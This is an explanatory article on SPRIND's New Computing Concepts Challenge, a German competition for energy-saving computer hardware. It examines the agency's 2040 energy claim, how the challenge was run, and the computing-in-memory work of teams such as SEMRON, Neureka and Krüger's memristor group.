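# SPRIND's New Computing Concepts Challenge: Germany's competition for energy-saving computer hardware

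## Why did SPRIND look for new kinds of computer?

The New Computing Concepts Challenge was a competition for computers that need far less energy, time or space than conventional ones. SPRIND, Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, invited applications in the summer of 2022 and began funding 14 teams that November. The main motive was the energy demand of artificial intelligence (AI), but teams could propose any kind of computing.

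SPRIND is a Leipzig company owned entirely by the Federal Republic of Germany. The government founded it on 16 December 2019 and finances it from the federal budget. When it announced the challenge, SPRIND (2022) described its task as finding technologies for the major problems of the day while keeping the value they create in Germany and Europe. Its challenges fund the work needed to turn basic research into a saleable product. SPRIND pays several competing teams at once and plans to continue only with the best.

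On the competition's page, *New Computing Concepts*, SPRIND asked for proposals that promised a significant reduction in energy, time or space, or tackled a problem that computers had so far been unable to solve. It did not specify how large the reduction had to be. It wanted the result to be useful in practice, so teams could choose a problem that comes up often or one whose solution would add substantially to knowledge. General-purpose designs were also welcome.

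The challenge was based on a vision of a future built around AI, in which tiny computers read countless sensors and large data centres train AI models and direct the flow of data. But SPRIND's example of a worthwhile problem was solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or air pressure change across space and time. Engineers and weather forecasters solve them on ordinary computers every day. A machine that could only solve these equations, but used far less energy to do it, would have fitted the call.

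### The technical case

SPRIND gave its fullest explanation in January 2023, in an article introducing Schneider and Kröger's German-language comic *Overcoming the Flaschenhals* ("bottleneck") (2023). SPRIND's argument starts from the fact that most people have little idea how a computer works, which is also why the agency commissioned the comic.

Almost all computers follow a design that John von Neumann described about 80 years ago, in which one memory holds both the program and the data. The processor fetches an instruction and the numbers it needs from that memory, does the arithmetic, sends the result back and starts again. Because instructions and data share a single channel, a faster processor helps only until it has to wait for them to arrive. This limit is called the von Neumann bottleneck. Chip designers reduce it with caches, which are small, fast memories close to the arithmetic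 units, but an AI model can consist of billions of stored numbers, far more than a cache holds.

Moving data also uses energy, because sending a bit along a wire means charging the wire. The US Semiconductor Industry Association and Semiconductor Research Corporation reported in *Rebooting the IT Revolution* (2015) that more than half of a processor's energy went on moving data, for example between memory and logic. A leading microprocessor of the time contained several kilometres of wiring, and wires become less efficient as they shrink.

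For decades, the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubled every 18 months to two years, a trend known as Moore's law. As the book chapter *Impact of the Digital Revolution on Worldwide Energy Consumption* explains, the energy for each operation fell by a similar amount, which kept total consumption in check while people computed more and more. The link between smaller transistors and lower energy use is now weakening. SPRIND wrote that shrinking had reached its physical limits, which is slightly imprecise, because physics still allows far lower energy use. In its *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020), SIA/SRC put the energy of one bit transition (a single switch between 0 and 1) in current processors at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The theoretical minimum, the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, some 3,000 times lower. But making the same transistors and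 wires ever smaller is a poor way to approach that minimum.

SPRIND concluded that step-by-step hardware development could not remove the bottleneck, and it pointed to two families of alternatives besides quantum computing. Neuromorphic computing uses hardware whose structure or signals imitate nerve cells and their connections. The brain is an attractive model because it runs roughly 10¹⁰ neurons on about 25 watts, according to SIA/SRC, though it gives up speed and precision in return. Analog computing works with continuous physical quantities, such as voltage or current, instead of digital bits. For instance, the current through a resistor is the product of voltage and conductance, so the resistor multiplies without any digital circuitry. Analog computing is less accurate than digital computing because noise disturbs a continuous signal more easily than a clear 0 or 1.

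### The economic case

SPRIND argued that companies had not already built such alternatives because the industry had coordinated so successfully. For decades, chip makers and their suppliers followed a common plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which set the next steps for every part of the business, so each company could invest enormous sums knowing that the others would be ready. An unconventional design has to compete with this established approach for money and carries far more technical risk. According to SPRIND's introduction to Schneider and Kröger, neuromorphic and analog computing therefore remained niche, outside the major funding programmes.

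However, EEPower's *Running Out of Power for Data Centers* recorded that the industry had ended the roadmap with its 2015 edition, which was seven years before SPRIND opened its call. The factories, design tools and software the roadmap left behind were made for conventional chips and could still hold alternatives back, which is probably the better version of the argument. The industry also knew about the alternatives. In 2020 SIA/SRC called for computing in memory, brain-inspired designs and other new approaches, and wanted $750 million a year to develop them, as part of an extra $3.4 billion a year in US federal research money. This supports SPRIND's main point, because the companies were saying that they would not pay for the work alone. But if Washington agreed, a German agency entering the field would have well-funded competition.

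SPRIND's example of what a competition can do was the Grand Challenges, the driverless-vehicle contests that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in the 2000s. SPRIND credited them with a breakthrough in autonomous driving that would have been unlikely without them, and with laying the groundwork for Google's sister company Waymo and for better lidar, the laser sensors that many driverless vehicles use. It also complained that mainly American technology groups, rather than the established German carmakers, had built on the contests.

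The comparison fits SPRIND's hopes better than its method. Vehicles all drive the same course, and each either completes it or doesn't. SPRIND's teams were to begin with theory and build hardware later, on problems they chose themselves, which makes it much harder to say who is ahead. SPRIND acknowledged that success was uncertain and wrote that this uncertainty was the reason for a public agency to try.

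### Could computing use all the world's energy by 2040?

SPRIND's most dramatic argument was that computing and communications would take up the world's entire capacity for energy production as early as 2040 if their energy use kept growing at its past rate. The agency repeated this in its performance report for 2021–22, in the chapter *Develop New, Resource-Saving Computing Concepts*, and again beside the comic. It named no source in any of the three.

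The likeliest origin is an appendix to the 2015 report by SIA/SRC, which has the same year and the same comparison. The calculation runs in three steps:

1. Extrapolate the world's computing capacity to 2040. This gave about 5 × 10²³ MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
2. Convert instructions into bit transitions. For general-purpose processors SIA/SRC used a formula fitted to 39 chips from 1971 to 2011, B = k × Mʳ, where B is bit transitions per second, M is the chip's speed in MIPS, k is about 3 × 10¹⁰ and r about 1.56. Under this formula a processor ten times as fast needs about 36 times as many transitions.
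3. Multiply the transitions by a fixed energy of about 10⁻¹⁴ joules each, a low value for whole systems in 2015, and compare the total with projected world energy production.

The second step is less reliable than it looks because SIA/SRC had no such formula for special-purpose chips, a class that includes the graphics processors on which most AI runs. They doubled the result for general-purpose chips instead, yet in their own projection general-purpose machines make up only one ten-thousandth of the capacity in 2040. The third step matters even more because it assumes efficiency stays the same for 25 years. SIA/SRC presented the line based on this assumption as a benchmark, not a forecast, beside a second line for a much lower target, in a report in which they asked the US government for research money. The line was reasonable as a warning about what would happen without progress.

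Later figures show how much depends on the fixed value. Victor Zhirnov, SRC's chief scientist, estimated in *New compute trajectories for energy efficiency* (2021) that the world's computers made about 10³⁵ bit transitions in 2018 and used about 10¹⁸ joules, or 300 terawatt hours (a terawatt hour is a billion kilowatt hours). That is 10⁻¹⁷ joules per transition. At the 2015 benchmark, the same transitions would have taken 10²¹ joules, more than twice the energy the world's consumers use in a year. The two values are not strictly comparable, because the benchmark includes memory and other parts of the system, but a thousandfold gap is large enough to determine whether the conclusion holds.

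The industry had softened the claim before SPRIND took it up. In 2020, SIA/SRC still described the energy use of general-purpose computing as doubling about every three years, while energy production grew by about 2% a year. But they added that the market would stop this growth, because people would buy less computing once energy ran short. A year later, Zhirnov wrote only that growth "may be not sustainable by 2040". The 2015 calculation assumes that computing grows while hardware stays the same, whereas SPRIND assumed that energy use itself keeps rising as before. RWTH Aachen, a technical university that took part in the challenge, stayed closer to the original by adding the words "with current hardware". The 2015 figure also covers only computing, not communications. The industry roadmap, which SPRIND blamed for crowding out new ideas, also carried the 2040 warning in its last edition,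 as Power Magazine reported in *Computers May Need More Power than the World Can Generate by 2040*.

SPRIND's past rate is something one can check, because the agency published one. In *Resistors with Brains*, a profile of MemLog, a company from the challenge, SPRIND put energy demand for computing at 1.67 petawatt hours in 2010 and 2.31 in 2020. (A petawatt hour is 1,000 terawatt hours.) That is a factor of 1.38 in a decade, or about 3.3% a year. Continuing it gives:

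- 2030: 2.31 × 1.38 ≈ 3.2 petawatt hours
- 2040: 3.2 × 1.38 ≈ 4.4 petawatt hours

The world consumed 28.6 petawatt hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*. Generation is somewhat higher because grids lose some of the power. 4.4 petawatt hours would be about 15% of 2025 consumption, and a smaller share of whatever the world generates in 2040. It would be less than 4% of final energy consumption, which also includes fuels for vehicles, heating and industry and comes to roughly 120 petawatt hours a year. If computing's electricity use grew at SPRIND's published rate, it would not match the world's 2025 consumption until the late 2090s.

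The IEA's figures for data centres are lower still. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put their consumption at 485 terawatt hours in 2025 and projected 950 for 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand. The IEA's November 2026 outlook raised the projection to roughly 1,000, as Euronews reported in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). These figures exclude phones, home computers and other equipment outside data centres. SPRIND did not define its total, which presumably includes some of that equipment. SPRIND's profile of MemLog also wrongly labels its 2030 figure as demand for "AI computing". That figure continues SPRIND's series for computing in general, and is three times what the IEA expects for all data centres, with or without AI.

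Growth could speed up, and data centres are growing much faster than 3.3% a year. If their consumption kept the pace the IEA expects for this decade and doubled twice more after 2030, it would reach about 4 petawatt hours in 2040. That would worry grid planners, but it would still be far below the world's energy production.

### The case without the 2040 claim

Most of SPRIND's argument does not depend on the date. Moving data wastes energy whether computing uses 3% or 30% of the world's electricity, and the call also covered time, space and unsolved problems. Power does constrain AI, but locally. The IEA found in *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* that data centres accounted for around half of the growth in US electricity demand that year, but only a small share of growth worldwide. The IEA expects that by 2027 a single server rack the size of a large refrigerator could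 draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Data centre developers are already waiting for grid connections. Sensors and wearable devices have to run on batteries, so a large energy saving decides whether a product is possible.

The harder objection is that conventional computing keeps improving. The IEA estimates that better software and hardware have cut the energy for each AI task at least tenfold a year. Total consumption still rises, because more people use AI and because newer uses, such as video generation and AI agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. A new kind of computer therefore has to beat conventional computers that are improving quickly, and even if it does, users may use the energy saved for more computing. The slides that Zhirnov and colleagues from the chip industry presented in 2021 also include the remark that a lot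 of work on computing in memory, the favourite alternative, had brought no breakthrough in energy efficiency, because moving the data still took a lot of energy. That is a reason to fund several different ideas at an early stage, as SPRIND did, and to expect most of them to fail.

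## How was the challenge run, and how did it end?

SPRIND expects most teams in its challenges to miss the goal, and it designed the format accordingly. According to SPRIND, a challenge usually lasts several years and has two or three stages, with teams eliminated after each. Jano Costard, who runs the challenges, said in an interview in SPRIND's annual report, *TAT–SACHEN #2023/24*, that teams compete for the money to continue, not for a big prize at the end. Each team requests the amount it needs, and SPRIND considers the request when choosing among them.

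In the same report, SPRIND's director Rafael Laguna de la Vera and the author Thomas Ramge contrasted this with ordinary research funding, in which one group is comfortably funded for three to five years and its rivals get nothing. They argued that teams progress faster when several work in parallel and learn from each other. Costard added that some eliminated teams had told SPRIND they achieved in one year what would normally have taken more than three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because SPRIND had paid the teams and there is no comparison group.

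### From the call to the first stage

SPRIND announced the computing challenge on 29 July 2022, alongside one on long-duration energy storage. It invited start-ups, established companies, universities and other research institutions from Europe to apply, and they could bring in partners from anywhere. SPRIND's *Save Energy and Efficiently Provide Electricity for 10+ Hours* defined the eligible area for the energy storage competition as the EU, the European Free Trade Association, the United Kingdom and Israel. The computing challenge may have had the same rule. Applicants filled in an online form in English and needed no experience writing research proposals.

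Applications opened on 25 August and closed in early October, and SPRIND scheduled the selection for the end of that month. SPRIND usually screens applications for two to three weeks, invites the remaining applicants to pitch to a jury, and sends out the contracts directly afterwards. The first stage began in November with 14 teams, little more than three months after the announcement. According to Costard, applicants to other public programmes sometimes wait 18 months or even two years for their money.

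SPRIND could move this fast partly because it uses pre-commercial procurement, in which a public body buys research and development from several suppliers before a finished product exists. This involves less paperwork than a conventional grant and works for both universities and companies. SPRIND's *Challenges* named the Federal Ministry of Education and Research as the source of this challenge's funding.

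SPRIND also promises teams coaching and contacts. Two contracts from November 2022, both for other competitions, give an idea of the scale. For the energy storage competition, SPRIND (2022) hired Atrineo, a consultancy in Karlsruhe, for €804,000 and expected the work to take 40 hours a week for six to eight teams. For a competition on turning carbon dioxide into durable products, SPRIND's *Begleitung und Beratung während einer Challenge* (2022) lists a price of €292,225 and 15 hours of work a week. Under both contracts, the consultants were to support both the teams and the jury, a slightly awkward combination because the jury eliminates some of the teams. No such contract is known for the computing challenge, so it is unclear how much coaching its teams received.

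The 14 teams met in Leipzig on 27 and 28 February 2023. SPRIND's *Challenge Days* (2023) reports nearly 50 guests, including international experts from science and industry. Every team presented its project, and SPRIND encouraged the teams to look for ways their approaches might complement each other. Although they were rivals in the challenge, Costard thinks a team's real competitors are the products already on the market.

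### Theory first, hardware later

According to *Develop New, Resource-Saving Computing Concepts*, teams would use the theoretical first part to specify the hardware their concepts needed, and the second to build it. The second part was to have a separate call, open to teams that had not taken part in the first.

This order saves money, because a design on paper costs far less than a manufactured chip, and it let groups with a good device join after the start. But the jury would have to choose between concepts before anyone had built them. Costard later said that SPRIND wanted data from demonstrations and was "not interested in seeing another iteration of a concept". Teams can get some data from simulations, but a simulation of an unusual device is only as accurate as the team's knowledge of the device's faults.

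The budget also depended on the second part. In July 2022 SPRIND had announced that the selected teams would receive several million euros over two to three years. This could mean each team or all of them together, but SPRIND's general description of its challenges promises several million to "successful teams". On the challenge's own page, SPRIND gave the limit for the first stage as €250,000 per team over nine months. The most it could have spent on the teams in that stage was therefore:

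14 × €250,000 = €3.5 million

The actual sum may have been lower, since teams apply for different amounts. The limit works out at about €28,000 a month per team, which is enough to pay for a few researchers and their software but not to develop and manufacture an advanced chip. A team hoping for €2 million in total would have had to get €1.75 million of it after the first stage. By comparison, SPRIND's challenge on antiviral drugs started with nine teams and had a total budget of €25 million for three years.

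### An open goal or a shared measurement?

SPRIND had to compare teams that had chosen different problems before it could eliminate any of them. The research ministry had already held a competition in which every team solved the same problem. Semiconductor Engineering reported that the ministry based three pilot competitions on SPRIND's concept, including one for the most energy-efficient AI hardware.

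Teams had to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that often causes strokes, in hundreds of electrocardiograms, each a two-minute recording of the heart's electrical activity. They could design a custom chip or use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. According to Fraunhofer IIS's *Energy-saving AI chip wins innovation contest* (2021), the winner would be the team that used the least energy while reaching an accuracy of at least 90%. Fraunhofer explained that energy use matters because a smartwatch can record a heartbeat for long periods, but analysing the recordings drains its battery.

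Breiling, Kundu and Reichenbach, who took part, wrote that 27 academic teams applied, 11 entered and four won. Research minister Anja Karliczek presented the prizes on 11 March 2021. One winner, a team from Freiburg, received €1 million to implement its ideas, according to the University of Freiburg's *Innovation Challenge "Energy-efficient AI-System"*. That is four times what a team could get in the first stage of SPRIND's challenge.

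Fraunhofer IIS, a research institute for integrated circuits, was involved in two entries, which worked independently for 15 months and took very different approaches:

- ADELIA did most of its arithmetic with analog circuits. Ordinary digital memory cells held the weights, the stored numbers that a neural network multiplies its inputs by, and a grid of resistors and switches did the multiplying and adding. Each layer of the network passed its result to the next as an analog signal, which avoided the energy cost of converting it to digital and back. Breiling and colleagues reported 450 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per inference, meaning one run of the network.
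- Lo3-ML was mainly digital, but stored its weights in resistive memory, which keeps its contents without power. A small core stayed awake to collect the slowly arriving heart data, while the main core switched off until there was enough to analyse. This saved up to 95% of the energy compared with leaving both cores on. Breiling and colleagues reported 270 nanojoules per inference.

Lo3-ML was among the four winners. The energy figures seem to be for finished designs, as Breiling and colleagues described ADELIA as "ready for chip implementation". A watch that ran Lo3-ML's network once every two minutes would use about 0.0002 joules a day on it, while an ordinary button cell stores more than 2,000 joules. At that level, the sensor and the display use far more of the battery's energy than the AI does.

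With a shared measurement, a jury can rank an analog design against a digital one without deciding in advance which idea is more promising. The analog entry used two thirds more energy than the mainly digital Lo3-ML, even though it was designed for a 22-nanometre manufacturing process and Lo3-ML for a much older 130-nanometre one. This shows that analog designs do not always use less energy, but it does not isolate the effect of analog circuits, because the two designs also differed in their memory, their manufacturing process and how long they were switched off. Measuring energy fairly is difficult enough that the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) had a project, *KI-EKG*, to develop a method for it, again with heart recordings as the example.

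The drawback of such a rule is that it determines much of the solution in advance. Solving partial differential equations was SPRIND's own example of a worthwhile problem, but a computer built for that purpose could not have entered. Nor could a technology that was too immature for a chip design within 15 months. Teams had no reason under the rule to exceed 90% accuracy if that took more energy. Even the two Fraunhofer entries ended up with similar neural networks, despite their different hardware. Some of the work applies to other tasks, although the competition tested entries only on heart recordings. CeTI, a research centre whose members belonged to a winning team from Dresden, planned to use its chip design in a glove that recognises gestures.

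SPRIND's leaders do not quite agree on this trade-off. Laguna and Ramge called for clear success criteria that teams must meet at short intervals. Costard said that measurable targets make teams easier to compare and increase competition, but may exclude important solutions that don't fit them, so SPRIND uses such targets mainly as a guide. Costard's concern is more serious in a search for new kinds of computer, because nobody knew which task the best idea would suit. A compromise was to let each team choose its problem and then measure its design against the best conventional computer for that problem. SPRIND called for a "significant reduction" in energy, time or space, which implied a comparison of this kind, but it did not specify how to make one.

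### Was there a second stage?

In January 2023, SPRIND wrote in its introduction to the comic by Schneider and Kröger that the teams would build hardware in a second stage from mid-2023. But SPRIND's page for the challenge gives July 2023 as the date of completion. The nine-month first stage, which began at the start of November 2022, would have ended at the end of that month, so the whole challenge seems to have ended with the first stage.

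Two other pieces of evidence do not fit this. On the same page, SPRIND also mentions additional funding after the first stage. In an undated announcement, *Neureka Advances to Second Round of SPRIN-D Challenge*, RWTH Aachen reported that its team was among those that advanced from the 14 in the first round to "phase 2", but did not say how many others advanced.

The most likely explanation is a timetable in SPRIND's 2021–22 report. It lists a first stage from 1 November 2022 to 30 April 2023 and a second from 1 May to 14 July 2023, with 2 to 15 teams. The report's online text merges this timetable with the one for energy storage, so it has no clear label. The timetable probably belongs to the computing challenge, because the dates fit, the energy storage competition was due to last until May 2025, and the same text contains fragments of SPRIND's German description of the computing challenge.

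If the timetable does belong to this challenge, RWTH Aachen's phase 2 probably lasted about eleven weeks in the spring and early summer of 2023, far too short to develop and manufacture a new chip. Both stages would then have belonged to the theoretical part, and the hardware would have followed from mid-2023. This reading fits most of the evidence, but SPRIND's page gives the first stage nine months, while the timetable gives it six. That difference could be explained if SPRIND later counted the two periods as one. The timetable was also only a plan, which SPRIND drew up before choosing the teams.

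SPRIND's list of challenges in its 2023/24 report helps to rule out a long hardware stage. It includes four challenges and leaves this one out:

| Challenge | Teams in each stage | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Broad-Spectrum Antivirals | 9, 6, 4 | November 2021 to October 2024 |
| Carbon-to-Value | 5, 3 | May 2022 to September 2024 |
| Long-Duration Energy Storage | 5, 4 | December 2022 to May 2025 |
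| Circular Biomanufacturing | 8, then 2–6 and 2–4 planned | November 2023 to October 2026 |

All four ran well into 2024, so the omission is consistent with the computing challenge having ended in July 2023. It doesn't show whether there was a short second stage before then.

A procurement notice would have been enough to settle the question for the energy storage competition, because SPRIND's coaching contract included an option for a 19-month extension to June 2025, which covers that competition's second stage. No known procurement notice or parliamentary answer settles it for the computing challenge, so it is unclear how many teams advanced with RWTH Aachen and whether SPRIND ever held the hardware stage in another form. It is also unknown why the challenge ended.

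The additional funding may not have been part of the challenge, since SPRIND had said from the beginning that it could keep supporting promising teams after a challenge ended. But the competition itself lasted about nine months instead of the two to three years SPRIND had announced. SPRIND also runs shorter competitions, called Sparks, which take six to nine months. Costard said Sparks were too short to develop much that was fundamentally new, "at least in terms of hardware".

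## Which teams took part, and what did they build?

On its page for the challenge, SPRIND does not name the 14 teams. They are also missing from its account of the Leipzig meeting, and SPRIND closed its 2021–22 report before the selection. Other sources point to three participants:

- SEMRON is a Dresden start-up whose chips compute with capacitors. Its chief executive, Aron Kirschen, talked about taking part in an interview, SPRIND's *SEMRON SECURES SEED FINANCING* (2024).
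- Neureka is a team from RWTH Aachen that set out to design a computer and its compiler together. RWTH Aachen announced the team's participation itself.
- The physicist Heidemarie Krüger and her group make memristors, components that keep whatever resistance they were last given. The company MemLog came out of this work.

The evidence that Krüger's group took part is slightly weaker. In its profile of MemLog, SPRIND mentions tests during the challenge as a step towards founding the company, but doesn't state outright that the group was one of the 14 teams. The sources also differ slightly on the number of teams. RWTH Aachen first wrote that it was competing with 14 other teams, which would make 15, but in a later announcement it gave the total as 14, as SPRIND does.

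The other 11 teams are unknown. SPRIND also supports computing projects outside the challenge, so a link to the agency does not prove that a team took part. For example, SPRIND (2026) lists Neuromorphic Fiber Networks, a group that computes with branching polymer fibres, in a booklet of start-ups and research projects without mentioning the challenge. The three known teams are probably not typical, because teams that founded a company or found investors had more reason to talk about taking part.

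### How computing in memory works

All three teams worked on computing in memory, which means doing arithmetic inside the memory that holds the data. It suits AI because a neural network spends most of its time multiplying inputs by stored weights and adding up the products.

Imagine a grid of wires with a memristor at each crossing. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows, and each weight is the conductance of one memristor, measured in siemens. (Conductance is the inverse of resistance, so 10 microsiemens is the same as 100,000 ohms.) Suppose that a column has two memristors:

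- First row: 0.2 volts × 10 microsiemens = 2 microamperes
- Second row: 0.1 volts × 20 microsiemens = 2 microamperes
- Total current in the column: 2 + 2 = 4 microamperes

The weights always stay in the memory. The circuit multiplies using Ohm's law and sums using Kirchhoff's current law, under which currents that meet in a wire add up.

A second column with 30 and 5 microsiemens would receive the same two voltages and produce 6.5 microamperes at the same time. A grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns does a million multiplications in one step, whereas a conventional processor would have to fetch a million weights first.

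Converting signals is one of several things that can use up the energy saved. The rest of the computer is normally digital, so the chip has to turn each input into a voltage and each output current back into a number. The large grid needs 2,000 conversions for its million multiplications, or one for every 500. The two-by-two grid needs four conversions for four multiplications, and would probably use more energy on converting than it saved. Grids therefore have to be large, unless the designers keep the signal analog from one layer of the network to the next, as Fraunhofer did in ADELIA.

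Memristors also differ from one another. If the 20-microsiemens device in the first column actually has 18, the column delivers 3.8 microamperes instead of 4, an error of 5%. Engineers can measure and correct every cell, or train the network to tolerate errors, but both take effort and the first needs extra circuits. In *Hafnium oxide-based nonvolatile ferroelectric memcapacitor array for high energy-efficiency neuromorphic computing*, Wang, Ye and colleagues list variability among the serious problems of memristor hardware, along with high read and write currents and "sneak paths", where current leaks through neighbouring cells. They were arguing for capacitors instead, so they had a reason to stress these problems, but the problems are well known.

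Finally, the weights have to stay where they are. Setting a memristor takes a stronger pulse than reading it, and often several attempts to reach the right value. If the model is larger than the memory, the chip has to keep fetching and writing new weights, which brings back the data traffic the design was meant to avoid. Because training constantly changes the weights, computing in memory is better suited to running a finished model than to training one.

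### SEMRON's capacitors

Kirschen and Kai-Uwe Demasius founded SEMRON in 2020. Their cells use memcapacitors, which are capacitors that keep the capacitance they are set to. The charge on a capacitor is voltage times capacitance, so the same sum can be done by adding charges. For example, 0.2 volts on 10 femtofarads and 0.1 volts on 20 femtofarads give 2 + 2 = 4 femtocoulombs.

Capacitors can save energy because a resistor turns energy into heat for as long as there is a voltage across it, while a capacitor draws current only as it charges. Even charging loses very little energy if the circuit raises the voltage slowly enough, a technique known as adiabatic charging. *Ultra-low-power memcapacitor device for neuromorphic computing* (2021), from the Max Planck Institute of Microstructure Physics, also lists a better signal-to-noise ratio as an advantage of capacitors. According to Demasius,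 all earlier capacitive designs were either impractical to manufacture or too imprecise.

The founders' solution was a layer that either lets an electric field through or blocks it, which changes the capacitance. Their first version stored the setting in a ferroelectric material, which stays polarised when the power is off. In *Energy-efficient memcapacitor devices for neuromorphic computing*, Demasius, Kirschen and Parkin (2021) describe using a grid of 156 of these cells to train a network that could tell apart the letters M, P and I in five-by-five-pixel images.

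Later figures are much larger, but some come from the company's statements in Tech.eu's *SEMRON secures €7.3M Seed funding for industry-first 3D AI semiconductor chips* (2024), and one comes from the plan for an EU-funded project, described in CORDIS's *Innovating 3D-stacked AI inference chips to deploy multibillion-parameter LLMs on edge devices*. TOPS/W stands for trillions of operations per second per watt.

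| Figure | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Three letters recognised with 156 cells | Experiment | Demasius and colleagues |
| Dynamic range of 1 to 1,478 | Tests of single devices | Max Planck Institute of Microstructure Physics |
| Cells only 45 nanometres wide | Simulation | Demasius and colleagues |
| 29,600 TOPS/W | Model of the arrays | Demasius and colleagues |
| 20 times the energy efficiency at chip level | Company statement | Tech.eu |
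| AI models up to 1,000 times larger | Company forecast | Tech.eu |
| 100 times lower cost for the same performance | Project plan | CORDIS |

29,600 TOPS/W is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. SIA/SRC put the energy of one bit transition in a current processor at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so SEMRON's cell would do a whole multiplication for the energy of three or four switches between 0 and 1. That would be extraordinary in a finished chip, but the figure was calculated for the arrays. The Max Planck Institute also gave a figure of more than 3,500 TOPS/W, but did not make clear whether it had been measured.

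SEMRON claims much less for the whole chip, a 20-fold improvement in energy efficiency. If a conventional chip managed 10 TOPS/W, that would bring it to 200 TOPS/W, less than 1% of the modelled figure. Converters, control circuits and the remaining data traffic could easily account for the gap. A 20-fold improvement would still save a lot of energy, if SEMRON can show it on a chip that customers can buy.

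Low heat matters to SEMRON mainly because it wants to stack its memory cells in hundreds of layers, which would overheat if each layer used much power. Kirschen's goal is to run large AI models continuously in a phone or headset on a few hundred milliwatts. Some rough arithmetic shows why this is difficult with separate memory. A language model with a billion 8-bit weights normally uses all of them for every token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. If fetching one bit from the phone's main memory takes about 5 picojoules, each token needs:

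8 × 10⁹ bits × 5 × 10⁻¹² joules = 0.04 joules

On 0.3 watts, the phone could produce only seven or eight tokens a second, even if the arithmetic used no energy. With ten billion weights, it would produce less than one token a second. Storing the weights in the same cells that do the multiplying would save most of the energy used to move them, but only if the whole model fits, which is the reason for the layers.

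SEMRON already had its device when the challenge began, and used the challenge to develop a prototype compiler. It raised its €7.3 million soon afterwards, at the end of January 2024, which brought its total funding to €10 million. Join Capital led the round, and new investors included SquareOne, OTB Ventures and Hermann Hauser. Kirschen told SPRIND that he had met one of the investors at the agency's Venture Days in Leipzig in June 2023, and that the investor visited SEMRON in Dresden a week later. He also described regular conversations with SPRIND's staff, including its director. Tech.eu did not list SPRIND as an investor, so the agency seems to have helped through introductions and advice. SEMRON might have found the money anyway, since its earlier backers included a former president at the chip manufacturer TSMC.

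It is less clear whether the stacked demonstrator now exists. In February 2024, Kirschen described it as the next step and said it would run standard AI models and do things that other approaches could not. The EU then supported it through a project called Aloe AI, under a 2024 call. According to the project description, SEMRON "is building the demonstrator". By 2026 the company had made several generations of prototypes and attracted interest from leading memory manufacturers, according to SEMRON's own text in SPRIND's booklet. There are no known public measurements of a stacked SEMRON chip running a large AI model.

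In 2024 SEMRON talked mostly about chips for smart devices, but in the same entry it now describes its technology as a way to compute inside 3D NAND flash, the stacked memory that stores photos and files in phones. This could make manufacturing much easier, because memory companies already know how to build hundreds of layers cheaply. But SEMRON acknowledges that noise and non-linearity have so far limited computing in this kind of memory. Non-linearity means, for example, that doubling the voltage doesn't exactly double the charge, which makes the multiplication wrong. SEMRON says it has solved both problems, but a memory manufacturer using the technology in a product would be much better evidence of that than the interest SEMRON reports.

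### Why two teams worked on compilers

SEMRON and Neureka both spent the challenge on compilers, which translate a program or AI model into instructions for particular hardware. A compiler for computing in memory also has to assign each of the model's weights to a place on the chip.

A neural network layer with 300 inputs and 300 outputs has 90,000 weights. If the chip's arrays have 256 × 256 cells, the compiler has to split the layer across four of them. The inputs for each output are then divided between two arrays, so the chip has to convert two partial results to digital form and add them. The four arrays have 262,144 cells in total, and about two thirds stay empty unless the compiler puts other weights there.

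Smaller arrays change the balance:

| Array size | Arrays needed | Cells in use | Output conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 34% | 600 |
| 64 × 64 | 25 | 88% | 1,500 |

The smaller arrays waste less space but need two and a half times as many conversions. The right choice depends on how much energy a converter uses, the size of the layers in typical networks and how well the compiler can fill the gaps. A designer who settles the array size first may leave the compiler with a problem it can't solve well.

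RWTH Aachen described Neureka as a project to optimise the compiler and the architecture together, using new computing-in-memory devices for AI "at the edge", meaning in sensors, vehicles and other equipment outside data centres. It aimed to beat conventional computers on both response time and energy efficiency. The university reported that Neureka advanced to the second round, but neither of its announcements included measurements, and no known papers present the project's results. It is therefore impossible to tell how well the approach worked, or whether the university has continued it under another name.

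The same job is harder for SEMRON's compiler because its chip has many levels. Kirschen explained that the resources for a calculation "criss-cross across many levels" instead of lying side by side. When one layer of a network passes its results to the next, the compiler should put the two close together, but a stack allows far more arrangements.

New hardware is of little use without this software, because AI developers write models in standard frameworks such as PyTorch and expect them to run. Without a compiler, a customer would need specialists to divide up every network by hand and start again whenever the model changed. New AI models appear every few months, while a new chip usually takes years to develop. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Next generation (European) computing* (2025), the Swiss researcher Juan Pablo Carbajal expected the "paradigm shift" to come in software, because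 memristor chips need a lot of new code to connect to existing programs.

Compilers also suited the challenge's small budget, because a few researchers can write a prototype. By connecting it to a simulator, they can estimate how much time and energy a real AI model would need on hardware that hasn't been built. Such estimates were probably the most useful thing a team could produce in a theoretical stage.

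### Krüger's memristor, MemLog and Techifab

Krüger discovered her memristor by accident in 2011, while her team at the Helmholtz-Zentrum Dresden-Rossendorf research centre was studying the magnetic properties of materials. The team saw a loop in the electrical measurements of bismuth iron oxide. The current at a given voltage depended on what had happened before, so the material had a memory.

The physicist Leon Chua had predicted such a component in 1971. Circuits have four basic quantities (voltage, current, charge and magnetic flux), and resistors, capacitors and coils each connect two of them. Chua argued from symmetry that there should also be a component connecting flux and charge:

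M = dΦ/dq

Here Φ is flux and q is charge. Voltage is the rate at which flux changes and current is the rate at which charge flows, so M equals voltage divided by current. M is therefore a resistance whose value can depend on how much charge has already passed through.

Krüger's component can hold values between 0 and 1, so it is suitable for storing weights. SPRIND wrote that no earlier memristor could both store digital and analog data and compute with them. This looks overstated, since the Max Planck Institute was already describing analog memristors as a common approach to computing in memory by 2021. SPRIND also claimed that Krüger's device calculates repeatably. That would be more important, because variation is a major problem in this type of hardware, but the agency gave no figures for it.

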